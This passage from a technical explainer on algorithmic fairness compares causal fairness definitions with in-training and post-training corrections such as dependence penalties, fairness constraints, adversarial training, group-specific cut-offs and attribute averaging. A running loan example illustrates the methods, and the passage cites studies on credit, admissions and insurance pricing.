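Another reply is to study something that researchers can change. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, point to experiments on *perceived* race, in which researchers change the name on a job application or hide an applicant's appearance. Kilbertus and colleagues also suggest intervening on proxies such as names and visual features. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe that most interpretations of such experiments repeat the original mistake. Even if they are wrong, changing the name on a loan application shows only how the lender reacts to the name,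 not how belonging to a group shaped the applicant's credit history over the previous twenty years. This reply therefore gives little support to estimates of indirect effects.

In the loan example, equal credit histories would still close the lending gap. The objection is to concluding from a direct effect of zero that the bank does not discriminate.

### When a causally fair rule has worse results

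Nilforoshan and colleagues accept the causal definitions for the sake of argument and examine the decisions they lead to. They simulated 100,000 applicants to a college where admissions decisions can use only race and test scores. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation and test scores. The people setting the admissions policy want more students to graduate and may also value diversity to varying degrees. The best policy that satisfied counterfactual fairness was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance of admission. Other policies would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

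In the loan example, the bank sees four types of applicant, with long or short histories in each group. Counterfactual fairness requires each type's chance of a loan to equal the average chance its members would have had in the other group, where their histories might have been different. For the type with the highest chance, this average can be equally high only if every type its members might have been also has the highest chance. Repeating the argument for those types eventually covers all four, for every set of counterfactual histories that fits the data. A counterfactually fair rule based on group and history must therefore give everyone the same chance.

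Suppose the bank can make 1,200 loans to its 2,000 applicants. A lottery gives 600 loans to each group on average, and 660 borrowers repay. The bank could instead lend to 500 people in group 0, all with long histories, and to 700 people in group 1, 400 with long histories and 300 with short ones. Of these borrowers, 750 would repay, so the bank would make more loans to group 1 and have more loans repaid than under the lottery.

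Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, policies that satisfy counterfactual or path-specific fairness are *strongly Pareto dominated* for nearly every possible distribution of applicants. This means that every decision-maker in a specified class would prefer the same alternative policy. These decision-makers rank applicants within each group in the same way and agree on which applicants are worth admitting, but they may value diversity differently.

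Some applicants may still be worse off under the alternative. In the loan example, group 0 receives 100 fewer loans than under the lottery. The alternative also refuses some people in group 0 with long histories while lending to people in group 1 with short ones. Someone who considers this unfair may prefer the lottery, and the theorem doesn't cover that preference. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem isn't limited to causal definitions.

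The lottery has exceptions too. If belonging to group 1 shortened everyone's credit history by exactly two years, the bank could add two years to each history in that group and lend to the applicants with the longest adjusted histories. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare. If the college also saw applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, a counterfactually fair policy could select by age but still not by test score. A bank that treats credit history as a resolving variable can keep its original rule, because that rule already shows no unresolved discrimination.

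Leininger and colleagues defend the strictest position by measuring performance on labels from an imagined fair world. A fairness constraint can raise accuracy on those labels even when it lowers accuracy on real records. This argument is plausible when the real labels record biased decisions, such as past loan approvals. It is less helpful to a lender whose labels record repayment, because the lender's losses occur in the real world.

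Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead include the value of diversity in the objective and choose the policy with the best expected results. Decision-makers would then have to estimate each policy's effects and agree on how much to value diversity.

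## How can training be changed to limit indirect influence?

Ordinary training minimises a model's errors on past records. In-processing methods also penalise predictions that depend on the protected attribute, or set a limit on that dependence. Most are meant to achieve demographic parity or equalized odds, but some are meant to block only particular causal paths.

Like reweighting, none of them can help a group-blind bank that knows only credit history to use that history and still treat the groups equally. This is true even if the bank decides partly at random. Suppose it lends to a share r of applicants with long histories and a share s of those with short ones, choosing at random within each type. The lending gap is

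(0.8r + 0.2s) − (0.4r + 0.6s) = 0.4(r − s).

Demographic parity therefore requires r = s, which means ignoring credit history. The share of correct decisions is then 0.55r + 0.45(1 − r), which is at most 55%, down from 75%. A bank that also uses the applicant's group can reach parity with 65% of its decisions correct, the same share as with repaired credit history.

### Penalties on dependence

The *prejudice remover* of Kamishima and colleagues trains a logistic regression to minimise

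−(log-likelihood) + ηR + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the labels. The last term discourages large weights w, a standard guard against overfitting. R is the number of training records times an estimate of the mutual information between prediction and attribute,

Σ P(ŷ,a) ln[P(ŷ,a)/(P(ŷ)P(a))],

where the sum runs over every combination of prediction and group. The developer sets η, which determines how much accuracy the model may give up for independence. To estimate how often each group receives a favourable prediction, the program averages the model's predicted probabilities over the group's members. A preliminary version used each group's average features instead, but this gave poor approximations.

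The model has a separate set of weights for each group, so it needs to know a person's group when it makes a prediction. In the loan example, a very large η would bring the average score to 54.6% in both groups. Applicants with long histories would score 64% in group 0 and 82% in group 1, and those with short histories would score 18% and 36%. But if the bank lends to everyone who scores above 50%, it would lend to the same people as before, and the 40-point gap would remain.

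The penalty doesn't remove this gap because it is calculated from probabilities instead of decisions. Before the correction, the mutual information with group was 0.020 for the probabilities and 0.086 for the decisions. The penalty removes the 0.020 but leaves the 0.086. A developer who uses a cut-off should therefore measure the gap again after applying it.

In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues extend the penalty to other measures of fairness. For equal opportunity, they calculate the mutual information only among people with a favourable label. To equalise accuracy, they replace the prediction with a variable that records whether the prediction was correct. Their method also handles several attributes at once. On the Adult dataset, they combined sex, race and relationship status into eight groups and reported lower bias with modest losses of accuracy.

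The program estimates the penalty from small batches of training records, and every batch needs enough people from every group. This is harder to achieve as the number of groups grows. In the CelebA photographs, one of the four groups that Monnier and colleagues studied was hundreds of times as large as another.

### Limits on the gap

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit how strongly predictions can depend on the attribute, instead of adding a penalty for dependence. They measure dependence as the covariance between the attribute and a person's signed distance from the *decision boundary*, the line that separates favourable from unfavourable predictions. In a logistic regression, this distance is the log-odds of the score. The covariance is a convex function of the model's weights, so standard software can reliably find the best model within the limit. Training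 uses the attribute only to calculate the covariance, and the finished model doesn't need it.

One version of the method maximises accuracy while keeping the covariance below a limit. The other minimises the covariance while limiting the loss of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues designed this second version for the "business necessity" clause in US law on disparate impact.

A small covariance doesn't guarantee a small gap in decisions. In the loan example, the log-odds of repayment are 1.10 for a long history and −1.10 for a short one, so a long history has a weight of 2.20. The covariance between a long history and group is 0.1 in absolute value, so the covariance between the log-odds and group is 0.22. As the developer tightens the limit on covariance, the weight shrinks and both scores move towards 55%. The score for a short history doesn't reach 50% until the weight has fallen to 0.34, so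 the developer can cut the covariance by almost 85% without changing any loan decisions. Just beyond that point, the bank lends to everyone and the gap drops from 40 points to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, constrain the decisions themselves. Their method turns fair training into a series of ordinary training problems in which some mistakes cost more than others. For demographic parity between two groups, each round minimises

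error rate + t × (lending rate in group 0 − lending rate in group 1).

If the penalty for a wrong decision is 1 and the groups are equal in size, this adds 2t to the penalty for every loan to group 0 and subtracts 2t from the penalty for every loan to group 1. Any learner that accepts weighted examples can solve the resulting problem. The program trains a model, measures the gap, adjusts t and trains again. The final predictor picks at random among the models from different rounds, with probabilities that minimize training error while keeping the gap within the limit.

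For the group-blind bank, the best rule depends on t as follows:

| Value of t | Who gets a loan | Lending gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Long histories only | 40 points | 75% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Everyone | 0 | 55% |
| Above 0.75 | Short histories only | −40 points | 25% |

No single rule here gives a gap between 0 and 40 points, but a random mixture of rules can. If the bank uses the first rule for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest, the gap is 10 points and 60% of decisions are correct. Each 10-point reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by 5 points. Two applicants with identical short histories may also get different decisions.

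*FIFA* (2022) explains that the program has to keep every intermediate model to make predictions, so the mixture takes a lot of storage when the models are large. The alternative is a *grid search*, which tries a range of values for t and keeps the best single model. This suits large models with few constraints, but in the loan example it could return only one of the three rules in the table.

Defrance and colleagues point out that in AI Fairness 360's version of the grid search, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the limit the developer sets, so a setting of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

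### When a model uses proxies to close the gap

Zafar's and Agarwal's methods can both use the protected attribute in training and still produce a group-blind model. Lipton and colleagues (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that such a model still treats people differently because of their group, through features correlated with it, even though the model seems to offer a way to equalise outcomes without doing so.

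In one hiring example, women have less work experience on average. A model trained without constraints selects candidates by experience and ignores hair length, which is irrelevant to the job. A group-blind model trained to hire men and women at similar rates favours long hair because hair length helps distinguish women from men. It hires some long-haired men it would otherwise have rejected and rejects some short-haired women it would otherwise have hired.

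The loan example can show how much a model gains from this. Suppose the bank also knows which of two phone networks each applicant uses. Network Q serves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, and within each group the choice of network is unrelated to credit history or repayment. This information does not help an unconstrained model. Under demographic parity, however, the most accurate group-blind rule is to lend to everyone with a long history and to 77% of the network Q customers with short histories. The bank then lends to 82% of each group, and 64% of its decisions are correct.

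That is far better than the 55% possible without the phone data, and nearly as good as the 65% possible with the group itself. The whole gain comes from using the phone network to guess the group. The 60 people in group 1 with short histories and the other network do not benefit from the correction. About 15 of the 20 people in group 0 with short histories and network Q get loans. All these people have the same 25% chance of repaying.

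Lipton and colleagues conclude that using group membership openly gives a better trade-off between accuracy and parity. Setting a different cut-off for each group would also help the people in group 1 who are misidentified from the phone data.

The choice of proxy can also affect behaviour. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a graduate admissions example from Lipton and colleagues' work. The group-blind model reaches parity by favouring applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in fields such as machine learning. This correction is meant to help women, but it disadvantages women who apply to study machine learning. If applicants respond to this incentive, the model may reinforce the gender division between fields, which produced the gap.

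### Training against an adversary

In *adversarial training*, a developer trains two models together. The main model turns a person's features into an internal *representation*, a list of numbers written Z, and uses it to predict the label. The second model, the *adversary*, tries to recover the protected attribute from Z. The main model minimises

(error in predicting Y) − η × (adversary's error in predicting A),

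while the adversary minimises its own error. The two take turns, each updating its weights in response to the other. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the developer hopes that Z contains nothing about the group and that any prediction based on Z will be independent of it.

Because Z combines all the features, this approach can address complex proxies, and unlike Johndrow and Lum's chain of repairs, it doesn't require the developer to model every feature. It also works on images and text. *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) lists several related methods. Some limit how much information Z can carry, and others estimate the mutual information between Z and the attribute and reduce it directly. Mehrabi and colleagues object that none of the methods they compared can show which features made the original model unfair.

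An adversary's failure to predict the protected attribute is only weak evidence that the information is gone, as with any test for proxies. Adversarial training can also be unstable and takes extra computing power. For these reasons, Monnier and colleagues estimated mutual information by counting instead.

In the loan example, a main model that receives only credit history must give everyone the same representation to defeat the adversary, and the 55% limit then applies again.

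### When the attribute nearly determines the label

Removing the attribute from a representation is hardest when the attribute strongly predicts the label. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, derive a limit that applies to every method:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A).

Here I(Z;Y) is the mutual information between the representation Z and the label Y, so it measures how useful Z is for prediction. I(Z;A) is the information about the attribute A that remains in Z, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty about the label once the attribute is known. The inequality holds because Z cannot contain more information about Y alone than about Y and A together. The information Z contains about the pair equals I(Z;A) plus the information it adds about Y once A is known, which cannot exceed H(Y|A).

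If the attribute determines the label completely, H(Y|A) is zero. A representation with no information about the attribute then has no information about the label either, so a model that uses it can predict the label no better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested six methods published between 2019 and 2021 on celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and sex as the attribute. They removed every blond man and every woman without blond hair from the training images, so that sex determined hair colour exactly. They then tested the models on images in which all four combinations of sex and hair colour were equally common. An uncorrected model was right 66% of the time, and the six corrected models were right 63% to 67% of the time. The corrected models' representations contained almost as much information about sex as the uncorrected model's (0.55 to 0.57, against 0.57).

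In the same test on the Adult dataset, the uncorrected model was right about only 1.2% of the people who broke the pattern, such as women with high incomes. None of the corrected models was right about more than 1.5% of them.

These are artificial extremes, but the methods began to fail before the link became perfect. In another experiment, the label was a handwritten digit and the attribute was its colour. Earlier studies had tested only cases where each digit's colour varied a fair amount. When Li and colleagues reduced the variation further, every method eventually did no better than the uncorrected model. They warn that strong links are common in small datasets. For instance, in one study that used brain scans to diagnose HIV, the patients were considerably older than the healthy controls.

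The bound explains why removal can be impossible, but removal can still fail when the bound is met. In the loan example, H(Y|A) is 0.67 and credit history provides only 0.13 of information about repayment, which is well within the bound. Yet removing the group from credit history destroys everything useful in it. The bound reflects how strongly the attribute predicts the label, whereas the bank's difficulty is that its only information about repayment comes from a feature that also reveals the group.

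### Cancelling one influence and keeping another

Every method described so far tries to remove dependence on the attribute, whatever its source. A developer who accepts some indirect influence needs to remove only the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to do this when every relationship is linear.

Suppose a lender uses savings, X, and the district where an applicant lives, P. Group membership influences both, and district also influences savings:

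X = aA + bP + noise.

The lender has decided that district is a proxy and should have no influence on the prediction. Let the prediction be uP + vX. If everyone's district were set to p, the prediction would be

up + v(aA + bp + noise) = (u + vb)p + v(aA + noise).

If u = −vb, the predictor becomes v(X − bP), and district no longer influences the prediction. The model subtracts the part of a person's savings that came from their district.

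The lender must therefore keep district as an input. If it deletes P, u is zero, and it can make u + vb zero only by setting v to zero, which means it must stop using savings as well. Deleting the proxy is enough only if the proxy doesn't influence any of the remaining features.

The lender must also estimate b correctly. The obvious method is to predict savings from district and subtract the result, E[X|P], but this can go wrong because group membership affects both. By the omitted-variable formula, a regression of X on P alone gives the slope

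b + a·Cov(A,P)/Var(P).

Let a = 4, b = 1 and P = 2A + noise, where the noise has a variance of 1 and the two groups are equal in size. The covariance of A and P is 0.5 and the variance of P is 2, so the regression gives a slope of 2 instead of 1. The lender would then use X − 2P, which equals 4A − P + noise. A one-unit rise in P now lowers the prediction by one unit, so district has as much influence as before, but in the opposite direction. The shortcut is safe only if the attribute doesn't affect the proxy or affects the feature only through the proxy. As with the biased loan officers, including A in the regression recovers the correct slope.

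A similar calculation applies from the skeptic's viewpoint, where the aim is to block every influence of the protected attribute except one that passes through a resolving variable. Suppose an employer accepts qualifications, M, as a legitimate ground for decisions and also wants to use previous salary, X = aA + bM + noise. If earlier employers paid women £3,000 less than equally qualified men, aA is −£3,000 for women and zero for men. A model that takes each applicant's sex as an input can add £3,000 to every woman's previous salary. This leaves bM + noise, which keeps the influence of qualifications and anything else that salary reveals about the applicant.

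Without sex as an input, the model has no general way to cancel aA and must exclude previous salary. This also discards the legitimate influence of qualifications on salary. Keeping a legitimate indirect path can therefore require a group-aware model.

These results depend on a correct causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues also assume linear relationships in the main case and leave experiments to others.

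### Training with causal paths

Other researchers incorporate the choice of paths into training. Nabi and Shpitser (2018) constrain path-specific effects. Chiappa (2019) infers hidden variables behind the observed features, then uses them to make predictions.

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for continuous attributes such as age. Comparing every pair of ages would be slow, so the method uses derivatives, which measure how much a prediction changes when one input changes slightly. The derivative should be zero along a forbidden path. It should match the derivative in the real data along a permitted path, so that legitimate features keep their proper weight.

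Both requirements matter, because a model can compensate for a blocked path. Edström and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to −X + Z + W + noise, where X was the protected attribute and both Z and W were correlated with it. They then trained a neural network with a strong penalty on the direct effect of X. The weight on X went from −1 to 0 as intended, but the weights on Z and W fell from about 1 to about 0.5 because the model had shifted part of X's influence onto these permitted features. The same shift happens when a developer deletes the attribute.

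One remedy, *fair tuning*, first trains an unconstrained network. It then adjusts a copy of the network to minimise the sum of three terms: the difference between the two networks' predictions, the size of the derivatives along forbidden paths, and the change in the derivatives along permitted ones. The developer chooses the weights for the last two terms.

The two requirements are compatible only if the attribute doesn't change the effect of the legitimate feature. The biased loan officers took the same 20 points off everyone in group 1, so a fair score can drop the penalty. If the officers had penalised only the members of group 1 with long histories, a long history would have been worth 50 points in group 0 and 30 in group 1, so no score that ignores the group could match both. When Edström and colleagues simulated an outcome with this kind of interaction, reducing one type of unfairness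 increased the other.

They also tested the method on Compas. They allowed race, sex and age to affect predicted reoffending through prior offences and the severity of the charge, but not directly. Fair tuning preserved the influence of the permitted features much better than the alternatives, but blocked the direct effects slightly less well. The constrained models had similar accuracy. The permitted features include arrest-based records that Johndrow and Lum consider racially biased, so whether the result is fair depends on whether it was fair to permit them.

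If the forbidden path passes through a mediator, the developer can predict the mediator from other features, excluding the protected attribute, then give the model this prediction instead of the mediator. The loan example has no other feature that could predict credit history, so everyone would receive the same value.

### Modelling how the data became biased

A developer may know more about how the records became unfair than about which fairness measure to impose. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer describe how the bias arose as a short program of rules with probabilities. During training, a neural network predicts the fair label, the program applies the assumed bias to this prediction, and the software compares the result with the biased label in the records.

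Suppose loan officers refused 30% of the creditworthy applicants in group 1 and made no other mistakes. If 75% of people with long credit histories are creditworthy, the recorded approval rate for those in group 1 will be 0.7 × 75% = 52.5%. A network that predicts 75% matches this rate after the program applies the bias, so training leads to the correct score and leaves the link through credit history intact.

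In simulations where the groups also differed for legitimate reasons, this method removed the bias and kept the legitimate difference, while the other methods pushed the whole difference towards zero. Adriaensen and colleagues also tested it on records of 856 students. The fair labels were real exam results, and the biased labels were predictions by people whom researchers had primed against male students. The method predicted the real results better than the other corrections. The other corrections appeared better when measured against the biased labels, so a developer without fair labels would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

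The developer must know the size of the bias or estimate it from a sample with fair labels. The software can't reliably learn the bias and the classifier together, because low approval rates in group 1 could reflect either prejudice or fewer creditworthy applicants. Small errors in the size used did little harm in the simulations.

The method can also address an indirect link if the developer believes that past discrimination shaped the features themselves. Suppose the bank assumes that, without discrimination, 80% of group 1 would have long histories, as in group 0. Of the 600 members with short histories, 400 would then have long ones. The model would score each of the 600 at (2/3 × 75%) + (1/3 × 25%) = 58%, which raises the group's average score to 65%, the same as group 0's. With a cut-off of 50%, the bank would lend to all of group 1 and 80% of group 0. However, the score estimates repayment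 in the assumed world without discrimination, and only 25% of those 600 people would actually repay.

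## How can predictions be corrected after training?

Post-processing does not change the trained model, so a bank can use it on a model it bought from another company or cannot afford to retrain. Most methods require each applicant's group at the time of the decision, which the law may not allow.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

The simplest correction gives each group its own cut-off. But in the loan example, everyone with a long history has the same score, so no cut-off can divide them and the bank has to use a lottery. Suppose it lends to a random 75% of group 0 applicants with long histories. In group 1, it lends to everyone with a long history and to a random third of the rest. Both groups then receive 600 loans per 1,000 applicants.

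In group 0, 450 of the borrowers repay, and 200 of the people refused would have defaulted. In group 1, the numbers are 350 and 300. The bank is right about 650 people in each group, or 65%, down from 75%. Repairing credit history gave the same result, but here the bank changes neither its data nor its model.

The bank could choose any common lending rate from 40% to 80%, not just 60%, and get the same overall accuracy, because refusing someone with a long history reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.5 on average, and so does lending to someone with a short history. At 40%, the bank takes loans away from 400 people in group 0 and makes no additional loans to group 1. At 80%, nobody loses a loan and 400 more people in group 1 get one, but 300 of them default.

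Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out the best rules of this kind for equal opportunity and equalized odds. For each group, they plot a curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. Choosing randomly between two cut-offs can achieve any point on the straight line between their points on the curve. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for every group, and if scores vary smoothly, one fixed cut-off per group is enough. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, so every group must be at the same point. The curves may not cross at a useful point, so the lender usually has to randomise, which makes its decisions less accurate for the groups it can predict well.

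The table applies the most accurate version of each rule to the loan example, with group 0's figures first.

| | No correction | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long histories who get a loan | 100% / 100% | 75% / 100% | 72% / 100% | 86% / 100% |
| Short histories who get a loan | 0% / 0% | 0% / 33% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 38% |
| All applicants who get a loan | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 58% / 40% | 69% / 63% |
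| Reliable applicants who get a loan | 92% / 67% | 69% / 78% | 67% / 67% | 79% / 79% |
| Correct decisions, both groups together | 75% | 65% | 69% | 67% |

Hardt and colleagues prove that the bank could not do better by building fairness into training instead, provided the original score is the true chance of repayment given the features and the group. The best fair rule then depends only on that score and the group. This holds for every fairness measure that depends only on labels, groups and predictions. If the score is merely close to the true chance, the corrected rule is close to the best one.

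Hardt and colleagues also discuss a fully mediated link, in which wealth differs by race and alone determines repayment. A score based on wealth fails equalized odds, and the correction raises it for one group and lowers it for the other. They compare this correction to affirmative action and argue that it compensates for the score's uncertainty, which makes the score more strongly related to race than repayment is. In the loan example, lending is also more strongly related to group than repayment is, with a gap twice as large.

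Their main test used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race in four categories. The label was whether a person later fell at least 90 days behind on any debt. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of avoiding this, which corresponds to the common cut-off of 620 points. The table gives the lender's profit as a share of what it would earn by using the most profitable cut-off for each group.

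| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not default, a single cut-off made it much harder for black people to qualify than for white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed the difference. Equalized odds cost the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity because it stopped the lender from benefiting from scores that predicted default better for white people. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would not default. The profit figures depend on the 82% break-even point and on a label that counts default on any account, which is far more common than default on a particular new loan.

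### Changing only borderline decisions

*Reject-option classification* changes only the decisions the model is least certain about. In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) assume that a biased decision-maker slightly raises the scores of a favoured group and slightly lowers those of a disadvantaged one. These small shifts change the outcome only for people near the cut-off.

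The developer chooses a threshold θ between 0.5 and 1. If a person's predicted chance of the favourable label lies between 1 − θ and θ, the program replaces the model's decision with the favourable one for members of the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable one for everyone else. This sets the cut-off at 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for everyone else, so θ = 0.6 gives cut-offs of 40% and 60%. The rule is best for someone who considers wrongly refusing a member of the disadvantaged group θ/(1 − θ) times as bad as wrongly accepting one (1.5 times at θ = 0.6), with the reverse for the favoured group.

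With the demographic-parity gap held at 5 percentage points, the best version of the method was more accurate than the best earlier method on all three datasets. It was right 77% of the time on the communities and crime data, compared with 67% for the earlier method. Its lead was only about one percentage point on the 2001 Dutch census and 0.3 points on Adult.

In another test, the model was trained on the 1971 Dutch census and applied to the 2001 census, by which time the gap between men and women had shrunk by more than half. As θ increased, accuracy rose at first and began to fall only after the gap in predictions had shrunk to about 20 points. This suggests that a correction can lower accuracy on old records but improve it on newer ones if inequality has since fallen.

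In the loan example, every applicant scores 75% or 25%, so there are no borderline cases and any θ below 0.75 changes nothing. At 0.75, every applicant falls inside the region. The bank then lends to all of group 1 and none of group 0, and only 40% of its decisions are correct. As with reweighting, a smooth trade-off requires many people with scores near the cut-off.

Kamiran and colleagues also offer a more cautious version based on situation testing. Before changing a borderline decision about a woman, the program finds the men whose records most resemble hers and gives her the outcome that most of them received. At the bank, the program would match an applicant from group 1 who has a short history with people from group 0 who also have short histories. Most of them defaulted, so the bank would still refuse the applicant. This version can catch unequal treatment of similar people, but it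 does not remove a fully mediated link.

Whether that is a fault depends on whether credit history is a legitimate explanation. If it is, the original rule contains no "illegal" discrimination by the measure used to split the Berkeley figures, and the demographic-parity correction creates an illegal difference of 28 points in favour of group 1.

### Four sources of a gap in scores

Some corrections change the scores themselves rather than the decisions made with a cut-off. This matters when a lender uses scores to set interest rates or has not yet chosen a cut-off. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity*, first measure how much of the difference between groups comes from each kind of link.

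They define unfairness using the squared *Wasserstein distance* between each group's distribution of scores and an average distribution. This is the average squared difference between the scores of people at the same rank in the two distributions. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), it equals the squared difference in their averages plus the squared difference in their standard deviations. Total unfairness is then the variance of the groups' averages plus the variance of their standard deviations.

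If a linear model's score is βX + γA plus a constant, the variance of the averages splits into three parts, so there are four parts in total. In the table, μ is the average of the feature X in a person's group, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in that group. The last two columns apply the formulas to the bank with biased loan officers, where β = 0.5 and γ = −0.2, and to the original loan example, where γ = 0.

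| Part | Formula | Biased officers | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mean | γ²Var(A) | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Indirect mean | β²Var(μ) | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Interaction | 2γβCov(A,μ) | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Indirect structural | Var(σ) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

At the biased bank, the direct and indirect links each contribute 20 points to the gap. Because the measure squares the gap, half the unfairness comes from the interaction between the two links. Setting γ to zero while keeping β at 0.5 would remove three quarters of the unfairness. The interaction is negative when the links work in opposite directions, as in Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring data.

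The *indirect structural* part arises when the features vary more in one group than in another. If two groups have the same average score but one group's scores are more spread out, more of that group's members will clear a high cut-off. Earlier methods for linear models left this part out. Tierny and colleagues also give an approximate formula for how much each feature contributes, which is simplest when features are uncorrelated within each group.

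### Standardising scores within each group

The most accurate correction for demographic parity, under squared error, replaces each person's score with the weighted average of the scores at the same rank in every group. This resembles Feldman and colleagues' repair, but it changes only one number per person instead of every feature. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the rule simplifies to

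corrected score = m̄ + σ̄ × (score − m)/σ,

where m and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores in the person's group. The bars denote averages of these figures over the groups, weighted by group size.

A developer who wants a partial correction can take a weighted average of the original and corrected scores. Giving the original score a weight of √ε leaves a share ε of the original unfairness, so an equal mixture leaves a quarter of it. The developer doesn't need to retrain the model, but does need each group's statistics and the group of each person whose score is corrected.

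Tierny and colleagues tested the correction on three datasets. In Crime, the model predicts violent crime rates in US communities, and the protected attribute depends on the share of black residents. In Law, it predicts law students' grades, with race as the attribute. In GOSSIS, which covers more than 130,000 intensive-care patients, it predicts blood pressure, with ethnicity as the attribute.

The table gives the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, which for two groups is the largest demographic-parity gap at any cut-off. The four parts add up to a different measure. The third column shows results for an earlier correction by Chzhen and Schreuder, which removes only the direct effect.

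| Dataset | Full model | Attribute deleted | Direct effect removed | Scores standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Law | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GOSSIS | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

On the Law dataset, deleting the attribute removed most of the gap, which suggests a large direct link and fairly weak proxies. On the Crime and GOSSIS datasets, neither deleting the attribute nor removing its direct effect made much difference. The gap there came mostly through the other features, and only a correction aimed at indirect links could close it.

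On Crime, closing it lowered the average share of variation that the model explained within each group from 46% to 38% and raised the model's typical error from 0.15 to 0.19. On Law, accuracy did not change, and on GOSSIS the typical error rose only from 10.3 to 10.4.

In theory, the correction brings unfairness to zero. The gaps that remain may reflect sampling error and scores that do not follow a normal distribution. The loan example violates that assumption badly. Group 0's scores have an average of 65% and a standard deviation of 20 points, and group 1's have an average of 45% and a standard deviation of 24.5. After the correction, both groups have an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 22.2, but the individual scores are as follows:

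| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 66% | 82% |
| Short history | 11% | 37% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the bank lends to the same people as before. Matching the averages and standard deviations of two distributions is enough to make them identical if both are normal, but not if each has only two values.

### Averaging out the attribute

A developer may want to remove only the direct link and keep the influence of legitimate features. Deleting the attribute doesn't achieve this, because correlated features absorb part of its weight. The economists Pope and Sydnor proposed an alternative in 2011: train the model with the attribute, then average its predictions over all groups. The score becomes

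f(x) = Σ P(a) E[Y | x,a],

where the sum runs over the groups. Every applicant is scored once as a member of each group, whatever their real one, and the weights are the groups' shares of the population.

Lindholm and colleagues developed the same idea for insurance, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) recounts. Their comparison with deletion explains why it works. A model trained without the attribute estimates

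E[Y | x] = Σ P(a | x) E[Y | x,a].

The two formulas differ only in their weights. Averaging uses the same weights for everyone. Deletion weights each group by the probability that a person with the given features belongs to it, so the model implicitly infers the group. In a simulation in *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), for example, smoking status is the feature that indicates a customer's gender.

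At the bank with biased loan officers, averaging the two groups' predictions gives applicants with long credit histories a score of (75% + 55%)/2 = 65% and those with short histories a score of (25% + 5%)/2 = 15%. This restores the correct difference of 50 points between long and short histories. The gap between the groups' average scores falls to the 20 points that credit history accounts for, compared with 23.3 points after deleting the protected attribute.

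In the original loan example, applicants with equal histories have the same chance of repaying in both groups, so averaging the two predictions gives the original prediction, and the lending gap stays at 40 points. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) describes a similar case, in which prices are the same with and without the attribute, and treats it as free of indirect discrimination. Insurance researchers therefore use "indirect discrimination" only for the absorbed part of a direct link, while Kamishima and colleagues' "indirect prejudice" also covers the mediated part.

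Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) make the legal case for the narrower aim in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. US law lets a business use a feature that differs between groups if it has a good enough reason. But they object that methods based on permitted causal paths don't limit how much influence can pass along such a path, so a lender could use a permitted feature as a proxy. They propose that each feature should keep the influence it has in the full model and gain none when the attribute is removed. For example, if postcode matters only as a clue to race, averaging race out leaves postcode with no weight. In their experiments, such corrections kept accuracy relatively high and reduced several common measures of disparity.

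Chzhen and Schreuder's correction does the same for a linear model, since it replaces each group's constant with the average constant. In the results above, averaging therefore reduced the gap compared with deletion from 0.13 to 0.08 on Law, where the direct link was large, and by at most 0.01 on the other two datasets.

Averaging also has practical limits. It requires the model to score each person as if they belonged to another group, with their other features unchanged, and people with that combination of features may hardly exist. In the Adult dataset, for example, almost no women are recorded as husbands, so predictions for this combination are almost entirely extrapolation.

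Grabowicz and colleagues also assume that the label doesn't affect the features. This assumption fails if, for example, a disease and a patient's age both affect a blood test used to predict the disease. Age then helps a doctor interpret the result, even if age doesn't affect the disease, and averaging over age would discard that information.

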